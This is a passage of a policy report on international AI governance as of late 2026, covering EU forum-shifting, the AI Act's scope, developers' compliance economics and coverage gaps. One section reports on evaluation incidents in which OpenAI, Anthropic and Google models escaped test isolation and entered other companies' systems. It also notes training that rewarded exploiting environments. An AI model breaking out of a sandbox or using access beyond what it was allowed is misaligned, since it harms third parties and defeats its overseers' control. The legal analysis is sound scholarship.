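The EU is the clearest forum-shifter of late 2026 because it is pursuing the same agenda in several forums at once. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said Brussels was working through the G7, the G20 and the UN, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). EU officials hoped the Democrats' victory in the US midterm elections would weaken President Trump's resistance. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, saw an opportunity in working with Congress but expected it to take time.

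The EU wants other governments to adopt safety rules, so its position is much like that of a country bringing a trade complaint. It warns that competition is pushing developers to release powerful models without enough safety testing. It also argues that incidents cross borders, citing how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A softer forum would do little to get other governments to adopt rules, so the EU looks for one where the important countries are present and an agreement is possible.

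Governments cannot get around a country's objection by choosing another forum. The United States, for example, can block proposals in the G7 and the G20, which work by consensus, and it has a veto in the UN Security Council. Other governments can outvote it in the General Assembly, but resolutions there are generally not binding. Moving a proposal to another forum can change the allies, the chair and the timing, but an agreement that binds American developers at home still needs American consent.

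A state can still benefit from choosing a forum with a sympathetic chair. After the Paris meeting, Britain wanted to take international AI standards to the 2027 G20, which it is due to chair, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). Unlike the G7, the G20 includes China and India, but that wider membership may lead to a vaguer text. Roberts and colleagues found that even within the G7, disagreement had kept governments to high-level measures with limited success.

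So far, states' search for a favourable forum has not changed how strict existing rules are. The AI Act still applies in full while diplomats discuss a pact elsewhere, and a weaker global minimum would not displace it, because both sets of rules would apply. European lawmakers could still lower the standard themselves by accepting compliance with a weaker pact in place of compliance with the Act. They might be tempted to do so if American participation depended on it. A similar bargain weakened the Convention's clause on companies.

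### Other explanations for the same record

Roberts and colleagues call AI governance a weak regime complex, in which most institutions work separately despite some links, such as the G7's use of work by the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI. They regard some of that separation as harmless, because there is little to gain from closely coordinating rules on autonomous weapons with technical standards for business. They think fragmentation has done harm where institutions try to write authoritative principles for the same subject.

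Roberts and colleagues identify two sets of obstacles to cooperation on AI. One is mistrust among states that see AI as a source of economic and military advantage. At the Security Council's first meeting on AI, in 2023, a Chinese delegate said that American export controls were undermining the prospects for cooperation. The other is dysfunction in international institutions, including overlapping mandates. States would mistrust each other even if there were only one forum, though. Roberts and colleagues suggest that an agreement among China, the EU and the United States might be enough to control the main risks, but in 2024 the three wanted different policies.

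Events since then support the emphasis on mistrust and differing policies. The United States declined the Paris Call but did not take its proposals to a rival international body, and China built an organisation around development needs that Western-led bodies had neglected. The Convention's private-sector clause is the only case in which bargaining produced a softer safety obligation, and the pressure there came from the possibility that the United States might not sign.

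A different reading is that AI has too many norms and too little authority. A 2019 study by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, which Guey and colleagues discuss, examined 84 sets of ethics guidelines and found that apparent agreement on a few principles hid wide disagreement about what they meant. Roberts and colleagues give the example of fairness, which every G20 member endorses even though China and the EU take opposite approaches to facial recognition. If norms are this flexible, a government can sign all of them without changing its policies, so it has little reason to choose among forums.

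This explains the UNESCO case well but does not apply to the whole field. The AI Act has a regulator and penalties. Voluntary norms can also become binding, since legislators may require companies to follow technical standards that began as optional. A government or company that gets its preferred wording into an optional standard may therefore benefit greatly if the standard later becomes mandatory, so the choice of drafting forum matters even where nobody can enforce the draft.

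Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system that matches or exceeds human ability across many kinds of task. In *High vs. Low AGI*, Max (2025) objects that the concept of a regime complex assumes a single subject, while advanced AI is two. Commercial systems fall under overlapping laws, standards and ethics boards, so the concept describes them reasonably well. Strategic systems, which states develop for military and intelligence purposes, belong to opposed security programmes. Their governance, Max writes, "escapes regime complexity altogether", because rivals lack shared norms, openness about their capabilities and any means of verification.

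If Max is right, better coordination among UNESCO, the Council of Europe and the EU would not address some of the most dangerous uses of AI. The Convention's exclusion of national defence is consistent with this argument. But the argument is theoretical, and it relies on a 2020 study of relations between the EU and Russia, in which trade and energy links survived a security crisis. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the EU steeply cut its imports of Russian gas, so commercial cooperation depended more on security than Max's analogy assumes.

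The boundary between the two spheres is also hard to draw for frontier models, because the same model can write a company's software and find weaknesses in an enemy's network. Max accepts that governments fight over this boundary and that some programmes deliberately straddle it. A government could put a commercial model's further development beyond the reach of civilian safety rules by reclassifying the model as a security asset, without joining, leaving or founding any international institution.

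## Whether developers can escape strict rules by choosing where to release

A company cannot escape a safety rule by reclassifying its model as a security asset, because only a government can do that. It also gains nothing by turning to UNESCO or the Council of Europe. Their texts address states, so a developer cannot join or leave either body or ask it for a ruling. A developer that sells its model in Europe must obey the AI Act whatever it has promised elsewhere, so it cannot choose its forum as a litigant might choose among courts.

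That last condition gives developers some choice over where and when they release a model and how they show that it complies.

### A rule that follows the customer

When enforcement began in August, Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the EU's powers over general-purpose models apply to any company that offers one in the EU, wherever it is headquartered. In some circumstances, a provider outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative inside it. The law firm Slaughter and May says this representative must do more than act as a mailbox.

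Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, in *AI regulation*, explain why a legislature would write a law this way. In their account, a government starts by regulating what happens on its own territory. Companies then comply, withdraw, or evade the law by moving the regulated activity to a laxer country while still serving customers in the strict one. The government can tolerate the evasion or extend its law across the border. Google Books is their example of successful evasion. Google scanned the books in the United States, where it could rely on the fair-use defence, and European readers could still use the service. Because copyright is territorial, Google avoided EU liability for the scanning.

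Developers can't avoid the AI Act's frontier safety duties by training a model elsewhere, because those duties depend on where they sell it. Choosing a friendly country inside the EU doesn't help either. Lancieri and colleagues describe how Ireland attracted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation, at other member states' expense. But the AI Office supervises model providers for the whole EU, so a developer based in Ireland would not get a more lenient regulator.

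Nobody appears to have documented a frontier developer moving its headquarters or its training to escape the Act. This fits the view of Lancieri and colleagues that evasion is relatively rare, even among companies with digital products, partly because companies know that governments can extend their laws. But it is weak evidence, because most frontier developers were already outside the EU.

Staying just below the computing threshold may not exempt a model from the strict rules either, because its autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in classifying it as a systemic risk, according to the European Commission. A provider above the threshold may argue that its model, as an exception, presents no systemic risk, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, but it must notify the AI Office within two weeks of reaching the threshold.

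Developers had slightly more scope to avoid the rules by choosing when to release. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. A company that rushed out a model in July 2025 therefore gained two years to comply, but only for that model, which newer ones have since overtaken.

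### Who signed the Code

Companies have the most freedom in how they prove compliance. On 1 August 2025 the Commission announced the first 26 signatories of the Code of Practice, Kroet (2025) reported. The list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* was shorter in September 2026, with 21 companies that had signed all three chapters and one that had signed a single chapter. These are the positions of the best-known developers:

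| Position | Developers |
|---|---|
| Signed all three chapters | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI |
| Signed only the Safety and Security chapter | xAI |
| Not on the list | Meta, and the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI |

xAI accepted the chapter that matters most for frontier safety and has to show compliance on transparency and copyright by other means. Meta refused the whole Code in July 2025. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainties and included measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025). Meta could have opted out of individual chapters, as MLex (2025) pointed out, so it was turning down more than one objectionable part.

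Meta did not get a softer rule by refusing to sign the Code, and the Commission told providers that it would use the Code as its benchmark. A non-signatory has somewhat more freedom to choose its methods, and it may be harder to check, because the AI Office has to work out whether an unfamiliar procedure achieves the same result as the Code's. But it gives up the lighter paperwork and greater legal certainty that the Commission promises signatories.

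The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, who saw the requests at first hand because his firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office expected providers to have signed the Code or complied with its three chapters in another way. Signing the Code has not spared companies from scrutiny. Uuk reports that in November the Commission put further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, both full signatories, about recent safety incidents.

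Meta, the company that objected most publicly to the Code, has also stayed in the European market. It launched its personal AI agent, Muse, in the EU on 7 December 2026, after the United States and Canada, according to *Meta's Muse AI Agent Expands to the European Union* (Vegvari, 2026).

### Late releases and missing ones

American companies have held back AI products from Europe for years. Google launched AI Overviews, its AI-written answers to searches, in the United States in May 2024 and was extending them to more than 100 countries while Europeans still did not have them. CEPA, a think tank, reported that the companies described the delays as prudent and cited the EU's data protection law (the GDPR), its Digital Markets Act and the AI Act. Many European policymakers suspected that the companies were slowing their launches to make a political point.

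GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* provides better evidence than either side's claims. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, and uses public sources to look for the most likely cause of each delay. Of these releases, 11% reached the EU later than the United States or not at all. The figure for the UK was 7%. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

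The dataset has 68 such cases, apparently counting the EU and the UK separately. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of them mainly to regulation. The main obstacle was data protection law, especially its rules on training with personal data, and GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything. The finding about the AI Act deserves less weight than the one about data protection, because the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of the data and the Commission could not yet enforce them.

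In the GovAI data, the EU had more delays than the UK, although their data protection laws are broadly similar. GovAI attributes the gap to more aggressive enforcement in the EU and to slower guidance on how the law applies to language models. If that is right, developers respond to how they expect regulators to act as well as to the law itself.

Most of these delays are also a poor analogy for escaping a safety rule. Claude 3 Opus, then the highest-ranked model, reached European users of Anthropic's web app 71 days late, but European software developers could build on it from the same day as Americans. Anthropic had therefore released the model in Europe but held back one way of using it. Delays have also become rarer. GovAI found no European delays among models publicly released in the first five months of 2026.

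Access to the strongest models has instead depended on decisions in the United States. Anthropic judged the cybersecurity risks of Claude Mythos too great for a public release and gave it to selected organisations. It then released a safeguarded version, Fable 5, and three days later the US government ordered both models offline worldwide, according to CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026). In September, Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported that the EU had waited three months for access. GovAI suggests that American security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than European regulation is.

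A developer that kept a model out of Europe entirely would escape the duties the EU imposes, but Europeans would still face much of the risk. For example, someone in another country could use the model to attack a European hospital's network.

### What leaving would cost

A developer with worldwide revenue of $50 billion, a fifth of it from the EU, would lose up to $10 billion in revenue every year by leaving the EU. That is much more than a single maximum fine for breaking the EU's rules on general-purpose models, which is 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For this developer, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion.

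A company that leaves Europe loses less than its European revenue, because it also stops paying for the computers that serve its customers there. If it keeps 40 cents of each dollar of that revenue after such costs, it loses $4 billion a year by leaving. A year's absence would cost less than one maximum fine only if the company kept less than 15 cents of each dollar.

Few companies would face that choice, however, since they can also comply, or stay and break the rules. Assume that compliance costs $200 million a year in extra testing, security and staff. With a fine of $1.5 billion, breaking the rules is cheaper whenever the chance of being fined is below 13.3% (200 divided by 1,500). The table varies the assumptions, with yearly costs in millions of dollars:

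| Assumptions | Comply | Stay and break the rules | Leave | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of the maximum fine | 200 | 150 | 4,000 | Break the rules |
| 20% chance of the maximum fine | 200 | 300 | 4,000 | Comply |
| 10% chance of the fine, plus a 5% chance of losing the EU market for a year | 200 | 350 | 4,000 | Comply |
| EU share of 2%, compliance cost of 500, 40% chance of the fine | 500 | 600 | 400 | Leave |

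Leaving the European market is the best option only in the last row, which combines a tiny European business, expensive compliance and a strict regulator. The first row shows the more realistic danger. Regulators also rarely start with the maximum fine. If the likely fine were $500 million, breaking the rules would pay as long as the chance of being fined was below 40%.

The risk of exclusion from the market changes the result because the company could lose its whole European business. Even if the Commission never fines anyone, a 5% chance of a year's exclusion costs this company $200 million on average, as much as complying.

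It is reasonable to assume a low chance of punishment in late 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) describes criticism in Europe of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. It reports that several civil society groups complained in a November open letter that the most demanding duties rely on what providers declare about themselves. A regulator that cannot check a company's test results will rarely catch false ones.

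Companies may still comply because many already test their models and guard the weights to protect their own business, which the table doesn't account for. If the Act adds only $20 million to what a developer would spend anyway, a 1.3% chance of the maximum fine is enough to make complying cheaper than risking the fine. This could explain why so many American developers signed the Code, but it also makes their signatures weak evidence that the EU changed what they do.

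UNESCO and the Council of Europe appear nowhere in these sums, so withdrawing their texts would not change the result.

### Whether EU rules spread or drive business away

The "Brussels effect", a term from the legal scholar Anu Bradford, is the claim that strict EU rules spread worldwide because companies that must meet them in Europe find it cheaper to sell one version of a product everywhere than to make two. Lancieri and colleagues give the example of Apple, which moved its new iPhones to USB-C sockets worldwide after the EU required them. Regulatory arbitrage is the opposite response, in which a company uses differences between jurisdictions to operate under the laxer rules.

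The Brussels effect depends on a product being hard to split into regional versions, and frontier models only partly meet that condition. A developer tests once whether a model can help with biological weapons, and good security for the weights protects every customer, so developers will probably follow these parts of the EU's standard outside the EU too. Launch dates, individual features and paperwork are easy to vary by country, and the GovAI record shows companies varying launch dates and features.

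*OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI set out how its safety, security and transparency work fits the Code. This is weak evidence of the Brussels effect, because OpenAI had published its own framework for dangerous capabilities in 2023, before the Code existed, and may have described old practices in the new regulator's terms. Better evidence would be a safeguard that OpenAI added because of the Code and then applied outside Europe.

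Other evidence of the AI Act's influence is weak. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that model providers around the world still use the GDPR's terminology, while only Mistral, a French company, explicitly mentioned the AI Act, and only in a supplementary document. The paper describes this as a "Brussels Mirage", a phrase it borrows from a legal commentary. But privacy policies don't usually cover safety testing, and the GDPR has had years longer to influence them. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) found that people who publish models on Hugging Face refer to the Act mainly to document their own work. This shows that the law has reached ordinary developers' documentation, but not whether they tested their models.

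Governments have not converged on the EU's approach either. The Council on Foreign Relations essay *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* says that the EU, China, American states and dozens of other countries are building incompatible rules. Lancieri and colleagues had already expected fragmentation with "occasional bursts of cooperation", reasoning that AI matters too much to governments for any of them to let a foreign jurisdiction set the rules.

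The evidence that developers choose where to release to avoid strict rules is no stronger. If the AI Act were driving releases away, delays should have risen after its duties began in August 2025, but GovAI found no delays among public releases in early 2026. Delays could appear now that the Commission can impose fines.

Companies have had more success changing laws where they are. Lancieri and colleagues describe how technology companies used fears of losing the innovation race to press California's governor into vetoing an AI safety bill in 2024. They also describe how European companies used the same competition to shape the AI Act while legislators were drafting it. Markeviciute (2026) reports in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* that by July 2026 the European Parliament was considering changes to make data protection rules more workable for AI.

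### Chinese open-weight models

Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI release strong open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. This makes them a hard test for both claims.

*Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) explains that the AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties, but not models with systemic risk. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, makes the same point about Meta, which had not decided whether to publish the weights of its newest model. Formally, then, a frontier developer cannot escape the safety duties by releasing its model as open source.

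The Chinese models fit neither theory well. The Brussels effect would lead their developers to adopt EU standards to reach European users, while arbitrage would lead them to avoid the strict market. Instead, their models are available in Europe, often without the required disclosures. An article from EuroProspects reports that 88% of Chinese open-source models are accessible in the EU but only 12% disclose their basic training data. These figures predate enforcement. They also concern transparency, so they do not show whether anyone tested the models for dangerous capabilities.

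There are small signs of interest in EU rules. *EADC* (2026) introduces a test of language models against both Chinese and EU law, partly because EU rules can be a barrier to entering the market. The test measures how well models handle legal requirements, but it does not show that a developer has assessed the risk of a cyberattack.

European officials told CSIS, an American think tank, that they feared DeepSeek's success might start a race to the bottom, with companies skipping basic safety and security work to release similar small models quickly. Competition between companies would drive such a race, so it could happen even under a single global regulator if that regulator were weak.

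Open weights also weaken the EU's main sanction. Christakis and Raj (2026) recount in *DeepSeek One Year Later* that data protection authorities and other regulators investigated DeepSeek throughout 2025, while its use grew worldwide. A European company can run such a model on its own servers without sending anything to the developer. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that this complicates rules aimed at providers, and that risks embedded in the weights still need independent evaluation.

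A company of this kind would weigh leaving the EU quite differently. Suppose a developer has $400 million in worldwide revenue, 1% of it from the EU. Three per cent of its worldwide revenue is $12 million, so the €15 million ceiling applies, and the Commission may struggle to collect even that from a company with no European assets. Leaving would cost the developer at most $4 million a year, and Europeans could keep running the copies they already downloaded.

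## Which frontier risks no instrument covers

A developer that never offers its model in Europe normally has no obligations under the AI Act. UNESCO's Recommendation is voluntary and the Council of Europe's Convention is not yet in force, so in December 2026 none of the three texts binds such a company. One less obvious gap is that a company can be subject to the AI Act for the chatbot it sells in Germany and still run experiments that the Act may not cover.

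### Three kinds of gap

An actor gap exists when no binding rule applies to a developer, such as a company that trains and sells its models only in a country without AI legislation. An act gap exists when a developer has binding duties but one of its activities falls outside them. If a company that offers a chatbot in Germany also builds a targeting system for an army, the AI Act covers only the chatbot.

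In a vagueness gap, a rule applies, but its wording is too loose for anyone to identify a breach. Article 16 of the Convention requires testing "where appropriate", so a government that requires none can say it saw no appropriate case. An instrument covers the act, so this is not strictly a gap, but enforcement still stops when a competent body has to decide whether a breach has occurred.

Closing an actor gap requires another government's consent, and closing an act gap usually requires an amendment. A vagueness gap is easier to close because guidance can supply the missing detail, as the EU's Code of Practice does for Article 55 of the AI Act.

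### Six situations under the three texts

The Convention column below describes the position once the treaty is in force, and then only for states that have ratified it.

| Situation | UNESCO Recommendation | Council of Europe Convention | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model used only inside its developer | Covered, since the life cycle starts with research (para. 2) | Probably covered once staff can use it (Art. 3(1)(b) and 3(3)) | Disputed (Arts 2(1)(a) and 3(9)–(11), Recital 97) |
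| Model still in testing | Covered (para. 2) | Excluded, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law (Art. 3(3)) | Excluded before market release or use, except for real-world testing (Arts 2(8) and 3(63)); disputed for models later sold |
| Military and national security use | No exclusion; humans should keep life-and-death decisions (para. 36) | Defence excluded (Art. 3(4)); national security optional (Art. 3(2)) | Excluded if the purpose is exclusively military, defence or national security (Art. 2(3)) |
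| Model never offered in the EU | Covered in member states | Covered if the developer's government is a party (Art. 3(1)(b)) | Outside (Art. 2(1)(a)), though a system whose output is used in the EU is covered (Art. 2(1)(c)) |
| Open weights released from a country outside the Convention | Covered if the country belongs to UNESCO | No duty for that country's government (Art. 34 of the Vienna Convention) | Covered if available in the EU, even free of charge (Arts 3(10) and 53(2)) |
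| Capable model below the computing threshold | No separate category | General risk duties only (Art. 16) | Basic duties (Art. 53); safety duties only if tests or a Commission decision put it in the systemic-risk category (Art. 51(1)) |

UNESCO's text has the fewest exclusions, probably because governments could accept a non-binding document without them, but it closes none of the gaps in binding law. For now, the AI Act is the only one of the three instruments that creates duties, so most of what goes uncovered depends on the limits of its scope.

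A model that its maker keeps out of the EU can still reach it in another company's product. If the maker has clearly excluded the EU, the company that builds the model into a system sold there counts as the model's provider, according to BCLP. This formally prevents a gap in who is responsible, but it could leave a small German software firm responsible for testing and securing a frontier model that it did not train and may be unable to inspect.

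Open-weight models raise a similar problem after release. The European Commission counts offering a model for free as placing it on the market, so a Chinese developer that makes a systemic-risk model available to Europeans must meet the Act's safety duties even though China is outside the Convention. But anyone who downloads the weights can change the model. According to the law firm Steptoe, the AI Office treats anyone who significantly modifies a model as a new provider, and its indicator of significance is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training computation.

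Suppose a model took 3 × 10^25 operations to train. Someone who retrains it to remove its safeguards would meet this test only if the retraining took more than 10^25 operations. If it took 10^21 (an invented but generous figure), that would be about 0.003% of the original amount. The AI Office could still argue that the change was significant, since computation is only an indicator and a model without safeguards carries more risk. Until it does, the person who removed the safeguards has no safety duties under the Act.

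Only about 5 to 15 providers worldwide are above the computing threshold, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance software company. A model below the threshold can still enter the category on its capabilities, but Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the most advanced models', so the standard rises as those models improve. If a frontier model of 2026 can break into a hospital's network, a cheap model of 2028 with the same skill is just as dangerous to the hospital, even if it is far behind the frontier by then. The Commission could put the cheap model in the category because of its impact, but the safety duties would start only after that decision.

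### What happened in the 2026 tests

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The models were running with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI had tried to isolate them from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* describes how they got around the isolation, compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and entered Hugging Face's systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that two models took part in the intrusion, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal-only research model, and that the research model was the main driver. OpenAI said the models acted this way because they were trying to complete the tests.

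The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an OpenAI team saw models reaching the open internet in late May, and that an alert in June did not stop the evaluation. Training had also sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, describes a separate case in May in which OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. The Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had not filed the report that the AI Act required about this case.

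Anthropic then searched its own records and disclosed, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that Claude models had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. According to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner had left the internet connection on, so the models did not have to break out, and Claude mistook real systems for part of the exercise. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model, and the earliest incident dated from April.

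According to Soares, Google announced in September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test. The model had found information online and guessed credentials that it treated as within the scope of the test. Zhang Ying, a legal commentator, adds Meta's Muse Spark to the list in *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), an article on unreleased models and the law.

In each case the developer was testing how dangerous a model was before others could use it, as a frontier safety standard calls for, and the test itself caused the harm. At least two of the models involved were not products, so the incidents fit poorly under a law built around products.

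### Whether the AI Act covers a model that is not on the market

Zhang shows how three of the Act's definitions combine to limit its coverage. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A provider is defined as someone who places a general-purpose model on the market, and placing it on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time. A research model that never leaves the laboratory seems to fall outside all three definitions.

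Article 2(8) also excludes from the Act "any research, testing or development activity" before a model or system goes on the market or into service. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, interprets this as covering everything before any kind of deployment, from planning and experiments to the training that refines a finished base model. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels whom Soares interviewed, calls the Act "product legislation" and thinks experts have not settled how far the AI Office can act against a model before its release. The Office's powers include restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model on the EU market, but these measures achieve little if the model was never placed on that market.

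Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, sets out the fullest case for coverage. His most persuasive argument has four steps:

1. To be useful inside a company, a model usually has to become part of a larger system, with tools, permissions and access to data.
2. Under Article 3(11), a provider puts a system into service when it supplies the system for its "own use in the Union".
3. Under Recital 97, a provider that builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service should count as having placed the model on the market.
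4. The duties for general-purpose models therefore apply, even though no customer has ever used the model.

The second step is the weakest for American developers. If staff in California use a model on American servers, it is hard to describe that as use in the Union. An engineer logging in to the same system from a Dublin office might change the answer, and Pistillo accepts that nobody yet knows how courts will interpret the phrase. The third step depends on a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles of an EU law. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles but not to override them.

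The same recital also supports coverage because its exemption for purely internal processes excludes models with systemic risk, which "should always be subject" to the duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. This suggests that legislators did not want the most capable models to escape the duties by being used only internally, though a recital cannot impose those duties by itself.

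Pistillo also considers whether "placing on the market" might include a company's use of its own model. The Commission's general guide to product rules describes commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context, and its guidelines on general-purpose models list use for internal processes as an example of placing on the market. He finds this reading less convincing because it would leave little difference between placing something on the market and putting it into service.

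His last argument is that if the Act covered internal systems but not general-purpose models or the systems built on them, it would regulate a company's modest in-house tools but not its most powerful model. That would be odd, but legislators do sometimes choose odd results, and the rules for models are in some respects lighter than those for systems.

This matters because companies use their best models before anyone else does. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, and METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated that internal models were about two months ahead of public ones on average in early 2026, as Pistillo reports. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) connects the question to AI systems that build their own successors, since that work often happens inside a developer. Andrš warns companies not to assume that an in-house model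 is out of scope.

The 2026 incidents, however, happened during tests, which raise a separate legal question from internal use. Article 2(8) excludes the activity if the model was only in testing. But if European staff were already using the model for their daily work, the company had arguably put it into service, and a later test was no longer "prior to" that. Whether the exclusion applies could therefore depend on an access list that only the developer has seen.

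Article 2(8) has its own exception for testing in real-world conditions, but it fits planned trials better than accidents. The Act defines such testing as a trial outside a laboratory or simulated environment, carried out to collect data and check compliance. These developers were trying to run a simulation, even though a model that breaks into a real company has left it.

The Commission told Soares that the duties apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement", and the Code of Practice has similar wording. Pistillo cautions that this does not settle whether the Act covers internal models. A model that the Act covers must be safe throughout its life, including before release, but this does not establish which models the Act covers.

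The timing can give a developer a reason to abandon a model after an incident. Suppose a model breaks into another company's systems in March. If the developer sells the model in Europe in June, it had safety duties in March, but if it abandons the model, it may never have had any. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can announce that it has shut a model down and moved to another.

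*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. The models involved could make the difference. GPT-5.6 Sol is a commercial model, so if it was on the EU market, the duty to report serious incidents could apply to it. If an accident involved only a research model, whether it had to be reported would depend entirely on the disputed arguments.

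The Act's wording supports a fairly strong case for covering a model that a developer's European staff already use, but a weak one for covering a model that has only ever run in an American test environment, unless the company later sells it in Europe. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal cases against the two companies could open in December or January. Those cases may eventually lead to a ruling.

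The conduct may still be unlawful where the AI Act does not cover it. Zhang points out that a person who did what these models did would have committed several crimes, although the developers may have lacked the intent that hacking offences usually require. The EU's Product Liability Directive lets a manufacturer argue that a product left its control against the manufacturer's will. Gori doubts that this defence should succeed unless the company's efforts to prevent the loss of control are also examined.

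American state law goes further than the AI Act on internal use of models. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from such use, as Pistillo notes. According to Zhang, Illinois's law also covers development, but both states attach their main disclosure duties to deployment. Internal use is therefore a gap in the three international texts, but a large frontier developer in San Francisco still has legal duties covering it.

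### Defence and research in the two binding texts

The AI Act and the Convention both have exclusions for defence, but the exclusions differ in scope. The Act excludes systems by purpose. Article 2(3), reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, exempts a system used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is a ministry or a private contractor. A system sold to both an army and the public stays under the Act. Article 2(3) mentions only AI systems, so lawyers could dispute whether it exempts general-purpose models at all.

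The EU AI Act's exemption for defence and national security applies only to systems used exclusively for those purposes. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI excludes all national defence matters and lets each party decide whether to apply it to national security. The Act's exemption leaves fewer frontier models uncovered, because developers tend to sell the same model to everyone. However, the Act would not cover a system that a company built solely for an intelligence agency, even if it could do more damage than anything on the public market. The Convention would cover that system only if the government concerned had chosen to apply the treaty to such work.

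The Convention leaves less research uncovered than the AI Act does, because its research exclusion depends on the possible harm. If a model breaks into a company's records during a test, the test could fall outside the exclusion because the records may contain private data. The AI Act's exclusion of testing depends mainly on whether the model has been placed on the market or put into service, which a break-in does not change.

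The Act also exempts, in Article 2(6), models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A frontier company might want to claim this exemption for a model that helps train its next model. Pistillo thinks the exemption is too narrow for that, because Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at products. He borrows a test from REACH, the EU's chemicals law, which defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year.

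Applied to AI, this would exempt small experiments, such as training a model to misbehave in order to study the misbehaviour, but not a large internal model meant to make the company's products more capable. This is only an analogy, since the AI Act does not define scientific research and no chemical limit translates into computing power. If courts accepted the analogy, it would be hard to describe a test as controlled when its isolation had failed.

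### Whether overlap caused the gaps

If overlap caused a gap, there should be a record of one body leaving a matter to another that then did not take it up. The closest case is defence, where Recital 24 of the AI Act calls public international law the more appropriate framework for military AI. International humanitarian law requires many states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful, but not whether a frontier model might escape its operators' control. The Council of Europe's 1949 statute already put national defence outside the organisation's scope, so the negotiators of its AI convention were following an existing rule when they left defence out.

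Each body could therefore say that another was responsible. But governments had written these mandates, and the EU's treaties reserve national security to the member states. A single AI organisation founded by the same governments would probably have had the same exclusion. Overlap made the omission easier to justify but was not its main cause.

The research exclusions were also deliberate. Recital 25 of the AI Act justifies its exclusion on the grounds of innovation and freedom of science, and does not suggest that another institution will handle the risk. The Commission was negotiating the Convention for the EU while legislators worked on the Act, so coordination is a more likely explanation than neglect for the similarity between the two exclusions.

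Uncertainty about internal use arises instead because the Act follows the pattern of EU product safety law, which assumes that danger begins when a product reaches its users. That was a reasonable assumption about most AI when the Commission proposed the Act in 2021. California's law, passed four years later, explicitly mentions internal use. This suggests that the date of a law matters more here than the number of institutions.

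Overlap explains even less about the other cases. A model kept out of Europe is not covered because EU law has territorial limits and many governments have not passed laws of their own. Universal membership would help, but those governments would have to agree to join. The problems with the computing threshold and modified open weights arise within one EU law and its guidance. The loose wording of the Convention's Article 16 was negotiated in a single forum.

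The EU's plan to carry out the Council of Europe's AI convention through the AI Act may widen a gap in the coverage of development and testing. The EU's declaration of this plan, in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, does not mention either activity. The Convention would cover a test that endangered people's rights, but the AI Act may not. The declaration leaves room for other EU laws to cover such a test but does not name any.

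## What enforcement exists and what it has done so far

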